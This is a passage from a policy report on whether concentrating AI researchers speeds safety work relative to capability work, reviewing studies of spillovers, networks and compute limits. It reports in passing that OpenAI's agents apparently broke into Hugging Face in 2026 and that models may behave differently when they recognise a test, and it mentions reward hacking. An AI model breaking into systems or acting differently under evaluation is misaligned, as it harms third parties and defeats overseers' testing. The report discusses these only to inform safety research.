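| Top 1% | 0.250 | +78% |
| Top 0.5% | 0.274 | +88% |

The estimate for all inventors is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the bottom 90%, which Moretti did not report separately, Wiebe finds an elasticity of −0.035, so a cluster ten times as large would be associated with 8% fewer patents per inventor. He suggests that large clusters crowd out less productive inventors. Part of the pattern may come from how Moretti grouped inventors. He ranked them by the patents they had produced by the end of the period, so anyone who became more productive after moving to a large cluster was more likely to count as a star.

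Even so, the spread means that 0.0676 may not apply to AI researchers. Frontier companies pay extraordinary sums to a few people who may resemble the top 1% of inventors, but they also employ thousands of others who may not. A field that has recently taken in many beginners could also gain less from concentration than a smaller field of experienced researchers.

For relative speed, the average elasticity matters less than the gap between fields. Moretti estimated each field separately, but to do so he had to drop the control for events that affect a whole city in one year. Without that control, the elasticity is 0.262 for semiconductors, 0.187 for computer science, 0.145 for biology and chemistry, 0.104 for other engineering and 0.077 for other sciences. The gap of 0.185 between semiconductors and other sciences is about five times the gaps in the model's invented examples. If capability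 research behaved like semiconductors and safety research like the other sciences, concentrating both tenfold would cut relative speed by 35%.

There is no evidence that they behave this way. The field estimates are imprecise, and Wiebe's doubts about causation also apply to them. Still, the estimates don't support the assumption that all research gains about equally from concentration.

In the same data, the size of a city's clusters in other fields made no detectable difference, on average, to an inventor's output. But semiconductor inventors' output rose with the size of the local computer science cluster (elasticity 0.138) and of the other sciences (0.196). Computer science inventors gained nothing detectable from having semiconductor inventors nearby. Spillovers between safety and capability researchers could also be one-sided, and either group could be the one that gains.

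### When Kodak collapsed

Moretti's other main piece of evidence comes from Rochester, New York. In 1996 the camera film maker Kodak employed about half the inventors in the city. Demand for film collapsed as photography went digital, and the number of Kodak inventors in Rochester fell from 1,254 in 1997 to 204 in 2007. This decline is a useful test because nothing about Rochester caused it. If cluster size affects productivity, inventors at other companies in the city should have become less productive as Kodak shrank.

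Moretti left out everyone at Kodak and everyone else who worked on photography. He compared inventors who were in Rochester in 1996 with those who were elsewhere, including only those who patented in both 1996 and 2007. The Rochester group's log productivity fell by 0.206 relative to the others, a drop in productivity of about 19%. He reports that the Rochester cluster shrank by 49.2%.

These figures imply an elasticity well above 0.0676. The "49.2%" looks like a change in logarithms written as a percentage, because log cluster size falls by 0.491 in the regression behind this comparison. In that case the cluster shrank by about 39%, and dividing 0.206 by 0.491 gives an elasticity of 0.42. If 49.2% is an ordinary percentage, log cluster size fell by 0.677, and the same calculation gives 0.30. Moretti's own estimates from the Kodak case run from 0.13 to 0.25. He compared all non-Kodak inventors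 in 1996 with all those in 2007, and their average output fell much less, by 6% to 9%. He thinks the later average was higher because other Rochester companies had hired some of Kodak's best people.

The figure for Rochester might be larger than the one for the rest of the country for at least two reasons. People who patent in two years eleven years apart tend to be prolific, and the estimate for the top 1% of inventors, 0.25, is close to the Rochester figure. The comparison also covers eleven years, long enough for the loss of contacts and suppliers to have its full effect, while the main estimate relates output to cluster size in the same year.

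The most serious weakness of the Rochester comparison is that it can't separate the effect of the shrinking cluster from other local troubles. Moretti's main estimate controls for anything that affects a whole city in a given year, which is impossible with only one city. Kodak's suppliers lost orders, and Xerox, another large employer of inventors in Rochester, had difficulties in the same years. Moretti got similar results when he excluded Xerox. When he excluded technologies that probably supplied the photographic industry, the fall in output became larger for inventors observed in both years and smaller in the simpler comparison. Lost orders are therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall, but Rochester may have had other problems that no control captures.

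None of the ten problems Wiebe lists concerns Kodak, so the Rochester case is now the best support in Moretti's work for a causal effect. But it is a single case, and it concerns the loss of a dominant employer. At an elasticity of 0.3, a tenfold increase in the number of researchers in one place would double each researcher's output, and evidence from one city is not enough to make an effect that large believable.

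### Scientists who lost or gained colleagues

Other economists have used sudden events to study scientists, mostly at universities. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) examines the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities in 1933. Some departments lost many members and others lost none. Waldinger compared the later publications of the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed. Those who had lost colleagues did no worse than those who had not, even when the colleagues had been among the best in their field.

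Waldinger did find, in an earlier version of the paper, that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang (2010) reached a compatible result in *Superstar Extinction*. They identified 112 eminent life scientists who had died early and unexpectedly, and tracked their co-authors. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover, though a death can also open a field to newcomers. How close a co-author's topics were to the star's mattered more than whether the two had worked in the same place. Moretti cites this paper and Waldinger's as examples of research that did not find positive spillovers. That is accurate for Waldinger's results for departments, but Azoulay and colleagues did find spillovers from the stars to their co-authors.

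Gaining colleagues can even make researchers less productive. After the Soviet Union collapsed, several hundred of its mathematicians moved to the United States. They were strong in some branches of mathematics and had done little in others, so some American mathematicians had many new rivals while others had hardly any. George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that the Americans whose work overlapped most with the newcomers' became less productive. More of them moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing, and they were less likely to write a major paper. The newcomers' own papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no sign that the newcomers had greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

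Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger (2014) estimate in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* that American patenting rose by 31% in the fields of chemists who had fled Nazi Germany for the United States. The gain came from new people who entered those fields rather than from existing inventors becoming more productive, so a field can speed up while everyone already in it works at the same pace.

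#### Can these results and Moretti's both be right?

The simplest possibility is that Moretti's correlation is not causal and the true local effect is close to zero for both inventors and university scientists. But the results would not conflict even if the correlation were causal.

Moretti's elasticity predicts that losing a few colleagues changes a scientist's output very little. Output per scientist would fall by 0.7% in a department that lost a tenth of its members, and by less than 5% in one that lost half. Scientists' publication counts vary so much from year to year that a study could easily miss effects this small. Moretti needed hundreds of thousands of observations to estimate the elasticity.

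The two kinds of study also cover different people. University scientists are a mixed group, and in Moretti's data the effect is strong only among the most prolific inventors. Wiebe's negative figure for the bottom 90% is fairly consistent with what Borjas and Doran found among mathematicians.

Competition for jobs also differs. The number of posts in American mathematics departments hardly grew when the Soviet mathematicians came, so a job for a newcomer often meant one fewer for someone else. A company with a profitable new technology can hire the newcomer and keep the incumbent, and AI companies have been in that position for years, so crowding out is less likely there. Independent safety groups depend more on a limited pool of grants, so a large influx of safety researchers into one city could crowd some researchers out.

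Finally, Moretti's elasticity includes any gain from better matches between people and jobs, which are easier to find where there are many employers. Physicists in German departments in 1933 had no such market. If better matching explains most of the effect among inventors, gathering AI researchers in one city would help because they could change employers. Gathering them in one company would not bring that benefit, and noncompete clauses would reduce it in the city.

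The studies of co-authors may be the most useful ones for AI research. They suggest that a researcher's collaborators matter a good deal and that the rest of the department matters rather little. A safety researcher in London who writes papers with someone in Berkeley may already get most of the benefit of moving there.

### Twenty metres

Being in the same city region is only a rough measure of whether researchers meet. Christian Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied the Jussieu campus in Paris, where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move between buildings over many years. The university had to put them wherever there was space, so they had little say over their new neighbours. Pairs of laboratories that came to share a location became 3.5 times as likely to work together. The effect was strongest for pairs that would otherwise have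 had trouble finding each other.

Laboratories that moved apart kept collaborating, so proximity seems to matter more for starting a collaboration than for continuing it. Another reason Waldinger found so little effect in departments that had lost members may be that the remaining scientists kept their existing partners. This also suggests that researchers could get much of the benefit of concentration from a few months in the same place.

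Laboratories in the same location took on more weak projects as well as more strong ones, perhaps because trying an idea with a nearby colleague takes little effort. Their topics also grew more alike.

Maria Roche, Alexander Oettl and Catalini (2024), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, measured even shorter distances, among 251 start-ups in a large American co-working building that assigned offices at random. A start-up was more likely to adopt a web technology if a close neighbour already used it. This effect faded quickly with distance, and start-ups more than 20 metres apart on the same floor influenced each other no more than start-ups on different floors. The effect was strongest between companies that socialised with each other but were in different lines of business.

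Adopting a web tool is a much smaller step than making a discovery, so the result may not apply to research. But if useful conversation really fades within 20 metres, the relevant group in the model is far smaller than a frontier company's headcount. A laboratory that grows from 500 people to 5,000 doesn't put ten times as many people near each desk. Putting five small safety groups on a shared floor could increase the number of people nearby by much more than the laboratory's growth would, although the result for small city clusters is a reason for caution about how much the groups would gain.

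### How far knowledge travels inside a company

Companies can carry knowledge farther than conversation can. Most American inventors work for firms with inventors in more than one cluster. Giroud, Liu and Mueller (2024), in *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, find that growth in one cluster raises productivity in other clusters connected to it through the same firms, however far apart the clusters are. A London office may therefore benefit from the Bay Area's growth if its parent company also has an office there.

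Some kinds of knowledge spread more easily than others, according to Gaspar and Osawa (2025) in *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography*. Practical know-how and small improvements tend to stay in a region because people learn them by working together. Major breakthroughs usually end up in papers or patents that anyone can read. Gaspar and Osawa conclude that the internet, migration and long-distance collaboration have made knowledge less local over time.

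AI researchers post papers and code online within days, which should make location less important than it was for the inventors in Moretti's patent data, which end in 2007. But the success of a large training run depends heavily on practical know-how that frontier companies don't publish. If this know-how matters more to capability research than to safety research, proximity would help capability researchers more, even though both groups read the same papers.

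### Studies of AI research

The few studies of AI itself measure something narrower than the speed of frontier research. In *The network advantage*, Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues (2026) used data from 26 Chinese regions between 2006 and 2020 to test whether a region files more AI patents when the regions its scientists write AI papers with are filing more. A simple correlation would not show that one causes the other, because strong regions tend to collaborate with other strong regions. So they predicted which regions would collaborate from each region's number of leading universities per head, counting only those that dated from before the Cultural Revolution of 1966, long before anyone subsidised AI.

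Barabuffi and colleagues found that writing papers together raised AI patenting, but almost only in regions where private Chinese companies did most of the high-tech research and development. Regions dominated by state-owned or foreign-owned companies gained almost nothing from it. They conclude that collaboration can widen the gap between regions. In AI, too, useful knowledge can reach other places, provided that someone there can use it.

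The study provides little evidence on whether capability work speeds up more than safety work, because patents mostly record new products and methods, and few organisations patent an interpretability result or a test for dangerous behaviour. It also measures links between regions, not the effect of gathering more researchers within one region.

*AI Spillover is Different* (2025) follows employees instead of papers. It maps the movement of people with AI skills into 3,502 listed American companies from universities, private companies and other listed companies between 2010 and 2023. It also records how strictly each state enforces noncompete agreements. Tracking employees comes much closer to capturing how knowledge moves between frontier companies. But the study measures how productive the hiring companies become, and most of them use AI without trying to advance it. If a bank becomes more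 productive after hiring an AI engineer, that is weak evidence about whether the next frontier model will arrive sooner.

### What patents and papers leave out

Nearly all of this evidence counts patents or papers, and frontier companies produce few of either in proportion to their research. Moretti cites a survey in which drug and chemical companies sought patents for more than two-thirds of their innovations, while companies in food, textiles and steel did so for fewer than 15% of their new products. Software patents also rose sharply in the 1990s, at least partly because legal practice changed. Moretti allows for such differences by comparing inventors within the same field and year. That comparison would not correct for the difference in secrecy between frontier AI companies and universities, which exists within the same field and year, and often within the same city.

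People can also drop out of the data. Moretti's study includes inventors only in years when they file a patent. A similar study of AI papers would have no data on a professor after they joined a frontier company and stopped publishing, or would record a collapse in their output just when they may have begun the most important work of their career. Because many such moves are from dispersed universities to a few large companies, concentration could appear to slow research.

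The error could be large enough to reverse the answer on relative speed. Suppose a tenfold increase in concentration makes both safety and capability researchers 17% more productive, leaving relative speed unchanged. Suppose also that companies keep publishing the same share of their safety work but cut the published share of their capability work by a fifth because their rivals are now nearby. Published capability research per person would fall by about 6%, while published safety research per person would rise by 17%. A count of papers would then suggest that concentration had raised relative speed by 25%. If companies became more secretive about safety work instead, the same count would show a fall.

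Counts of patents and papers miss some of the work that concentration might speed up. A lunchtime conversation that spares someone a wrong approach usually leaves no record. Engineers who learn to keep a training run from crashing may bring a more capable model forward by weeks without producing anything to patent or publish. The counts miss such gains in both capability and safety research, and there is no reason to think they miss the same share of each.

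## How concentration changes which problems get studied

A close group of researchers can make fast progress on one approach and drop another before anyone has tested it properly. If the dropped approach was better, some of that speed was wasted. Even a perfect count of research output would not show whether researchers were working on the right problems.

An influential 1954 study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, so they blamed ulcers on acid. The study was flawed, but the consensus held until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium was responsible. If fewer researchers had known about the 1954 study, some might have kept looking for bacteria.

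### A model of scientists choosing between two methods

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a model from economics to study when this happens. Each scientist in a group can use an old method or a new one. They know how well the old method works, but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse, and only results from the new method can help them find out. Each scientist starts with an estimate of the probability that the new method is better, and uses it only if that probability is above 50%. After each round, scientists see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and revise their estimates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

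In Zollman's example, four medical researchers put the chance that a new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two try it. The treatment is better, but both trials happen to go slightly against it, each with a result that is one and a half times as likely if the treatment is worse. If all four researchers see both results, their beliefs fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four are now below 50%, so nobody tries the treatment again, and no new evidence can correct the mistake.

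Two such unlucky results have a 16% chance of occurring together. But if the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at 56% and run another trial of the better treatment.

Zollman then simulated larger groups in which the new method was always better. In one arrangement, the scientists formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. In another, everyone saw everyone's results. The fully connected groups settled much sooner, but more of them settled on the worse method. A third arrangement, a ring with one central scientist connected to everyone, fell between the two in speed and reliability.

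Fully connected groups make more mistakes because a run of unlucky results reaches everyone at once. After disappointing results from the new method, about four times as many people switched away from it in a fully connected group of six as in the most reliable network of that size. Good results also spread more slowly in a sparse network, which is why the more reliable networks are slower.

In the model, the only lasting mistake scientists can make is giving up a new method that is better. If the new method is worse, the scientists who use it eventually find out, however few colleagues they talk to.

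### When fewer connections help

In Zollman's main simulations, the new method succeeded 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with a much wider range of values. With ten scientists each making 1,000 trials per round, the ring was less than two percentage points more reliable than the fully connected group when the new method's success rate was 51%. At 52.5%, the difference vanished.

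The ring's advantage also shrinks as the group grows. With a hundred scientists and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups chose the better method 99.12% of the time and rings 100%. But the rings took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected groups. Researchers in most fields would not accept a hundredfold delay to avoid an error that occurs less than 1% of the time.

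Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, which in this model means few researchers, little data collected at a time, and two methods that perform almost equally well. For easier problems, it just slows everyone down. They never found a setting in which the ring was less reliable, but they think their results should lower confidence that the effect is common in real science.

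Experiments with people give the idea some support. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) describes several experiments in which connected groups searched for the best solution to a problem. Limiting what members could see sometimes improved the group's performance by making them try more varied solutions. He also compares exploration to a public good. Someone who tests an unpromising method bears the burden, while everyone shares the benefit if it works, so individuals left to themselves tend to explore too little.

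A research director can correct this by assigning a few people to unpopular approaches, which is harder to arrange across independent groups in a city. In a variant of the model, fully connected groups did better than groups connected in a ring once their members spent enough time trying the method they thought was worse. An organisation can also reduce the risk that all its researchers make the same mistake by keeping teams apart for a while. The Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams produce images of a black hole separately, with different methods, before comparing the images.

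Because AI researchers everywhere can read the same papers, gathering them in one place mainly spreads unpublished results and opinions about which ideas are worth pursuing. Company secrecy cuts connections between rivals but leaves many inside each company. *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* presents a model in which a similar pattern of connections works well. When conditions change quickly, the best networks in the model have a large, closely connected core and several small communities that make their own choices and exchange information with the core only slowly.

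### Evidence from other sciences

The most direct test of whether close communities get more things wrong comes from biomedicine. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) compared published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene with the results of a large programme of automated experiments. It matched 51,292 claims. To study the communities behind them, it used 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and gave consistent results in the experiments.

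Claims were more likely to replicate if the supporting papers had different authors and used different methods. Going from the least to the most independent authorship multiplied the odds of replication by 6.3 (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 9.8), which would raise an even chance of replicating to about 86%. The figure for independence of methods was almost the same. Papers that shared authors also agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers that did not.

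This result arises partly because two independent confirmations are better evidence than two from the same laboratory, which would be true even if close communities chose their problems well and did careful work. Danchev and colleagues also observed existing communities without changing how anyone worked, so other differences between the communities may have contributed. Still, if more of a concentrated field's claims are wrong, a count of its papers will exaggerate its progress.

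#### Large and small teams

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) used the citations of 65 million papers, patents and software products to study how team size affects the kind of work people do. According to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), they found that teams of three or fewer more often introduced new ideas, while large teams more often developed existing ones. Small teams built on older and less popular work, and large teams took up recent, prominent ideas, many of which had come from small teams.

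The finding depends on the disruption index, which gives a paper a high score if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, and a low score if they tend to cite both. Huang and Xie (2026) argued that the length of a paper's reference list distorts the index. They compared each paper with one randomly chosen reference at a time, averaged the results, and concluded that large teams are more disruptive.

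Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reply in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new measure makes almost every paper look disruptive. Most reference lists contain many obscure papers, and a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper citing it cannot produce a negative score. The original index classes 107 of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers as developing earlier work, but the new measure classes 106 of those 107 as disruptive.

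Lin and colleagues then compared 9.4 million articles. Among papers with equally long reference lists, those with several authors were more likely than single-author papers to be in the 5% that most strongly developed earlier work, especially if they had ten or more authors. This is decent evidence for the part of the original claim about large teams, though Wu is an author of both the claim and its defence. It is weaker evidence on whether small teams are more disruptive. It is also only indirect evidence about concentration, because a company with 5,000 employees can divide them into teams of three.

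#### Working at a distance, and newcomers

Working in the same place may help researchers find new ideas. In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (2023), Lin, Frey and Wu analysed 20 million papers and 4 million patents, and found that teams spread across several cities were less likely to make disruptive discoveries than teams in one city. This was true across fields, periods and team sizes. Distant colleagues were more likely to collaborate on technical work than on conceiving ideas and designing research.

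That result also relies on the disruption index. It doesn't contradict Zollman's model, because the model is about connections across a whole field and the study is about connections within one team. A small team could benefit both from working side by side and from not following every fashion among other teams.

Dominant scientists can also affect which ideas a field pursues. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. The deaths reduced collaborators' output, but papers in those fields by people who had never worked with the deceased scientist rose by about 8%. These newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

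Outsiders were apparently reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader was alive. A dominant laboratory might discourage newcomers in the same way, but this is hard for economists to test because laboratories don't usually disappear suddenly.

### Has AI research narrowed?

In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger and colleagues asked whether the success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, had drawn researchers away from other approaches. They analysed about 90,000 preprints and concluded that the diversity of topics had stopped growing. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones. They were also cited more, even after the analysis accounted for topic, year and the number of institutions involved, as Färber and Tampakis note in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research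 Based on Publications* (2023).

Färber and Tampakis also describe a study by Hagendorff and Meding (2021) of 10,000 papers from three machine learning conferences. Fashionable topics appeared in academic papers roughly two years after they appeared in company papers. Academics may have been following the companies' lead, or both groups may have been responding to the same discoveries at different speeds.

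A newer analysis, *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026), covers a longer period. It sorted 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics and measured how unequally the papers were spread. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose. Zhou and colleagues suggest that deep learning had begun to overshadow other topics, which would fit the earlier finding of narrowing. Average team size doubled over the three decades, from 2.1 to 4.2 authors.

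Their data end before chatbots became the industry's main product, so we can't tell from them whether the narrowing continued. The data also don't establish that concentration caused it. Deep learning worked better than most of its rivals, so researchers spread across many universities would have had good reason to adopt it too. A field can narrow because its members agree on the right method or because they settle too early on the wrong one.

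### The safety topics that companies choose

Companies and universities also choose different topics within safety research. Strauss and colleagues found that company authors concentrate on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Companies now do less research on ethics and bias, so most of that work comes from academics. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers in their sample, including those outside safety research, for keywords related to risky uses and behaviours. Companies wrote 30% of the whole sample, so a share below 30% in the following table suggests that they relatively neglect that topic.

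| Subject of the paper, fractional counts | Six universities | Five companies | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 46% |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 | 32% |
| Persuasion, flattery and reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 27% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 24% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 20% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 13% |

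The shares are calculated from the counts. The table omits copyright, which had only five papers. Reward hacking is when a model scores well in training without doing what its trainers wanted.

Companies publish a relatively large amount on errors that annoy customers but little on misinformation. Medicine is a less convincing example of neglect by companies, because universities have hospitals and only 26% of the medical papers were about safety. Academics also wrote little about these subjects, which together made up 6% of academic papers and 4% of company papers.

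Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, along with a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic risks and treats the model itself as the source of danger. Neither explanation depends on how close together the researchers work. If company safety researchers moved to twenty cities but kept the same employers, they would probably study much the same things. The distinction between employer and location may not matter much to a funder, though, because moving safety researchers from universities into companies would probably shift their work towards alignment and testing either way.

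Most of the neglected subjects also fall outside this report's definition of safety research, which centres on alignment and testing, so the shift could increase the amount of safety research under that definition. Delaney and colleagues found more worrying gaps in research on containing misaligned systems and on interactions between AI systems, both of which are clearly safety problems.

### Does safety research lose more?

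In Zollman's model, close contact does harm under conditions that seem to fit safety research better than capability research. Researchers can often run a new training method on a standard test and see within days whether it helps, but they have no such test for a new idea about controlling systems far more capable than today's. Safety research is also a small field. Its several hundred full-time researchers would be plenty to avoid mistakes in the model if they all worked on one question, but they are divided among many, and some questions may have only a handful of people.

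Capability researchers are also more likely than safety researchers to discover their mistakes. If one company gives up a good training method, a rival may use it to build a better product. If the safety field drops the right approach, researchers may not find out until a system fails.

Abandoning an approach and returning to it later could also be more harmful if safety depends on long chains of research steps. In the toy model described earlier, the chains finish only a year before advanced AI arrives, so a chain that everyone abandons for two years finishes too late.

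A modest increase in mistakes could cancel much of the benefit of concentration. Suppose that concentrating researchers tenfold makes each one 17% more productive, as in the earlier example, but lowers the chance that safety researchers have chosen a workable approach from 90% to 80% (both probabilities are invented). The expected amount of useful safety research then rises by only 4%. If capability researchers get the full 17%, the speed of safety work relative to capability work falls by 11%, even though individual productivity rises equally in both fields.

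But capability research may face equally hard choices. Nobody can cheaply test whether larger versions of current systems will do better in the long run than a different design. The evidence of narrowing described above covers all AI research, most of which is not safety research. If capability researchers have settled too early on an inferior approach, advanced AI will arrive later than it otherwise would, which raises the speed of safety work relative to capability progress. Safety researchers may also benefit when capability researchers all build the same kind of system, because there is then only one kind to understand.

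A more basic objection is that safety research may be too unsettled for the model to apply. The scientists in Zollman's model agree on which two methods they are comparing, what counts as success, and how to interpret one another's results. People in a scattered young field may agree on none of this. Two small groups that define and test for deception differently can't easily build on each other's work, and may not be able to tell whether they disagree. Working together could give them common definitions and tests, which they would need before they could face the kind of choice the model describes.

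Later work on the model strengthens this objection. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) found that a group can keep pursuing several approaches either by limiting communication or by having members with extreme beliefs. When communication is limited and beliefs are also extreme, the group never agrees on an answer. If many of the small safety organisations are strongly committed to their own approach and have little contact with one another, safety research may already have too much diversity to benefit from it.

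Closer contact also helps when there is a deadline. If a decision is due after 50 rounds, a ring of a hundred scientists that needs 1,977 rounds to be certain is too slow, but a fully connected group would very probably have found the right answer by then.

The argument that safety research loses more from concentration is therefore weakest for work such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, where researchers can agree on a measure and check one another's results quickly. It is more plausible for theoretical work on what alignment requires, because theorists get little feedback and could all follow one persuasive colleague for years. But theorists also most need a shared vocabulary, which is harder to develop if they are kept apart. Bringing them together while paying a few to pursue unpopular approaches would probably be safer than either extreme.

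## Which kind of research gains more from working together

Nobody has estimated a spillover elasticity for safety research, so any guess about whether it is higher or lower than the one for capability research has to start from how the two kinds of work differ. These differences don't all favour the same side. Capability researchers depend more on scarce chips, and they usually find out sooner whether an idea worked. Safety researchers often need to study models that only a few companies own. They may build less on one another's results, and some of what they produce makes AI systems more capable.

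### When chips limit the experiments

If colleagues make researchers 17% more productive, research speeds up by less than 17% when everyone is waiting for chips. How much less depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, a company short of chips can largely make up for it with more or better researchers. If it is below 1, extra researchers achieve less and less until the company buys more chips.

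Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If companies responded by buying much more computing per researcher, the two inputs can probably replace each other. This reasoning gives an elasticity of 2.58.

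But researchers may need experiments on models close in size to the best ones, not just computing in general, and those experiments grow more expensive as the best models grow. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

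Both results come from the same 27 observations, one per company per year, and the data are crude. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they used one news report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume it was always a third of training computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. The error would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, because the method relies on changes over time. If the ratio changed a lot, both results could be wrong, the second one badly. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the later paper, which calls their findings inconclusive. Lacking a better estimate, some people use a figure of about 0.7 from manufacturing, as Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a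 Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes.

This uncertainty matters less here than in the debate that prompted the estimates, about AI systems replacing researchers in enormous numbers. Suppose researchers account for a third of the cost of capability research, in line with an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the cost of training models. The table shows how much research would speed up if researchers became more productive and the number of chips stayed the same.

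| Elasticity of substitution | Researchers 17% more productive | Researchers ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (first estimate) | +6% | +218% |
| 0.7 (manufacturing) | +5% | +73% |
| 0.1 (invented, close to the second estimate) | +3% | +5% |

The elasticity greatly affects the last column but has little effect on the one before it. For a gain as small as 17%, the share of the cost that goes on researchers matters most. Scarce chips would cut the benefit of concentration for capability research to about a third of what the simple model gives, or to nothing if the elasticity really is zero.

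Safety research probably needs fewer chips than capability research. A theorist needs hardly any, and a small organisation that tests other people's models may spend most of its budget on salaries. If researchers made up 80% of the cost (an invented figure), the same 17% would speed up safety research by 13%, and relative speed would rise by about 8%. This difference therefore favours safety research when people move closer together without getting more chips, as when they share a building. The evidence is thin because no one has published the share of safety spending that goes on computing.

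Joining a frontier company usually gives researchers access to computing power as well as colleagues. Someone who wants to retrain a large model in twenty slightly different ways may gain much more from the computing power than from the colleagues.

Good colleagues can also save computing time by talking someone out of a pointless experiment. A little evidence for this comes from AI agents. In *TasteVal* (2026), an agent got more out of the computing it used for experiments when it could think for longer about which ones to run. The most elaborate version was 1.38 times as efficient as the same model at its ordinary maximum effort and cost 53% more in total, but the confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. *AutoScientists* (2026) recommends running only as many experimenting agents as the chips can keep busy, and adding agents that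 analyse results when the experiments start to look alike. A crowded laboratory might likewise assign its next recruits to criticise plans.

### Knowing whether an idea worked

Capability researchers can divide work easily when they share a measure of success. If the goal is to make a program run faster on a chip, ten people can each try a different change and keep the one that speeds it up most.

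*AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested this with groups of four AI agents writing such programs. Some groups worked independently, some shared what they had learned, and some both shared and took on specialised roles. Sharing alone produced faster programs than independent work in five of seven comparisons, but programs 13% and 31% slower in the other two, both with the weaker of two models. Groups with sharing and roles did better than the independent agents in all seven, by 2% to 27%. The experiment did not establish whether they would still do better with the same amount of computing, but it suggests that contact helps more when someone decides who does what.

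Safety researchers often lack such a measure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative about a model outside the test settings. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 arguing that the usual tests, which send a model one request and count refusals, may miss how it behaves as a conversation develops. Having ten people try to make a model safer is less useful if their manager can't tell which attempts worked.

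The contrast is one of degree, because some capability work is also hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues say that a new model architecture is hard to verify, while a change that makes an existing model run more cheaply is easy to verify. In safety research, a team looking for ways past a model's safeguards knows immediately when it has found one.

Clear measures of progress let more people work on a capability problem at once, which raises the ceiling described earlier. They also let people cooperate from a distance. A researcher in Toronto can read a score from Beijing and know whether the method is worth copying, without meeting anyone involved. Where there is no agreed score, people have to judge one another's work through long discussion, which is much easier in the same room. Clear feedback therefore favours capability research when a company adds people to a project, but safety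 research may gain more when existing researchers move closer together. No study has compared the two effects, and the experiments with agents all used tasks with a score.

### Access to frontier models

Outsiders usually get to test a frontier model only when it is almost finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three problems with this. A model can do serious harm while the company is using it internally, well before release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model does not cover. And a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Apollo, which looks for signs that models deceive their developers, gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. That behaviour arose too early in development for a test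 of the final version to have caught it.

A safety researcher at a frontier company can compare versions of the model from different stages of training, look up the data behind a strange behaviour, and ask the engineer who designed the training. Capability researchers need the same access, but those who work on frontier models already have it because they work at frontier companies. A safety researcher who moves from a university to Anthropic therefore gains access that a capability researcher moving from OpenAI mostly had already.

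Access to frontier models is the clearest advantage that safety research gets from concentration in one organisation. Concentration in a city doesn't provide this access, and it matters for only some safety work. Theorists can manage without frontier models, and a lot of interpretability research uses models that anyone can download.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

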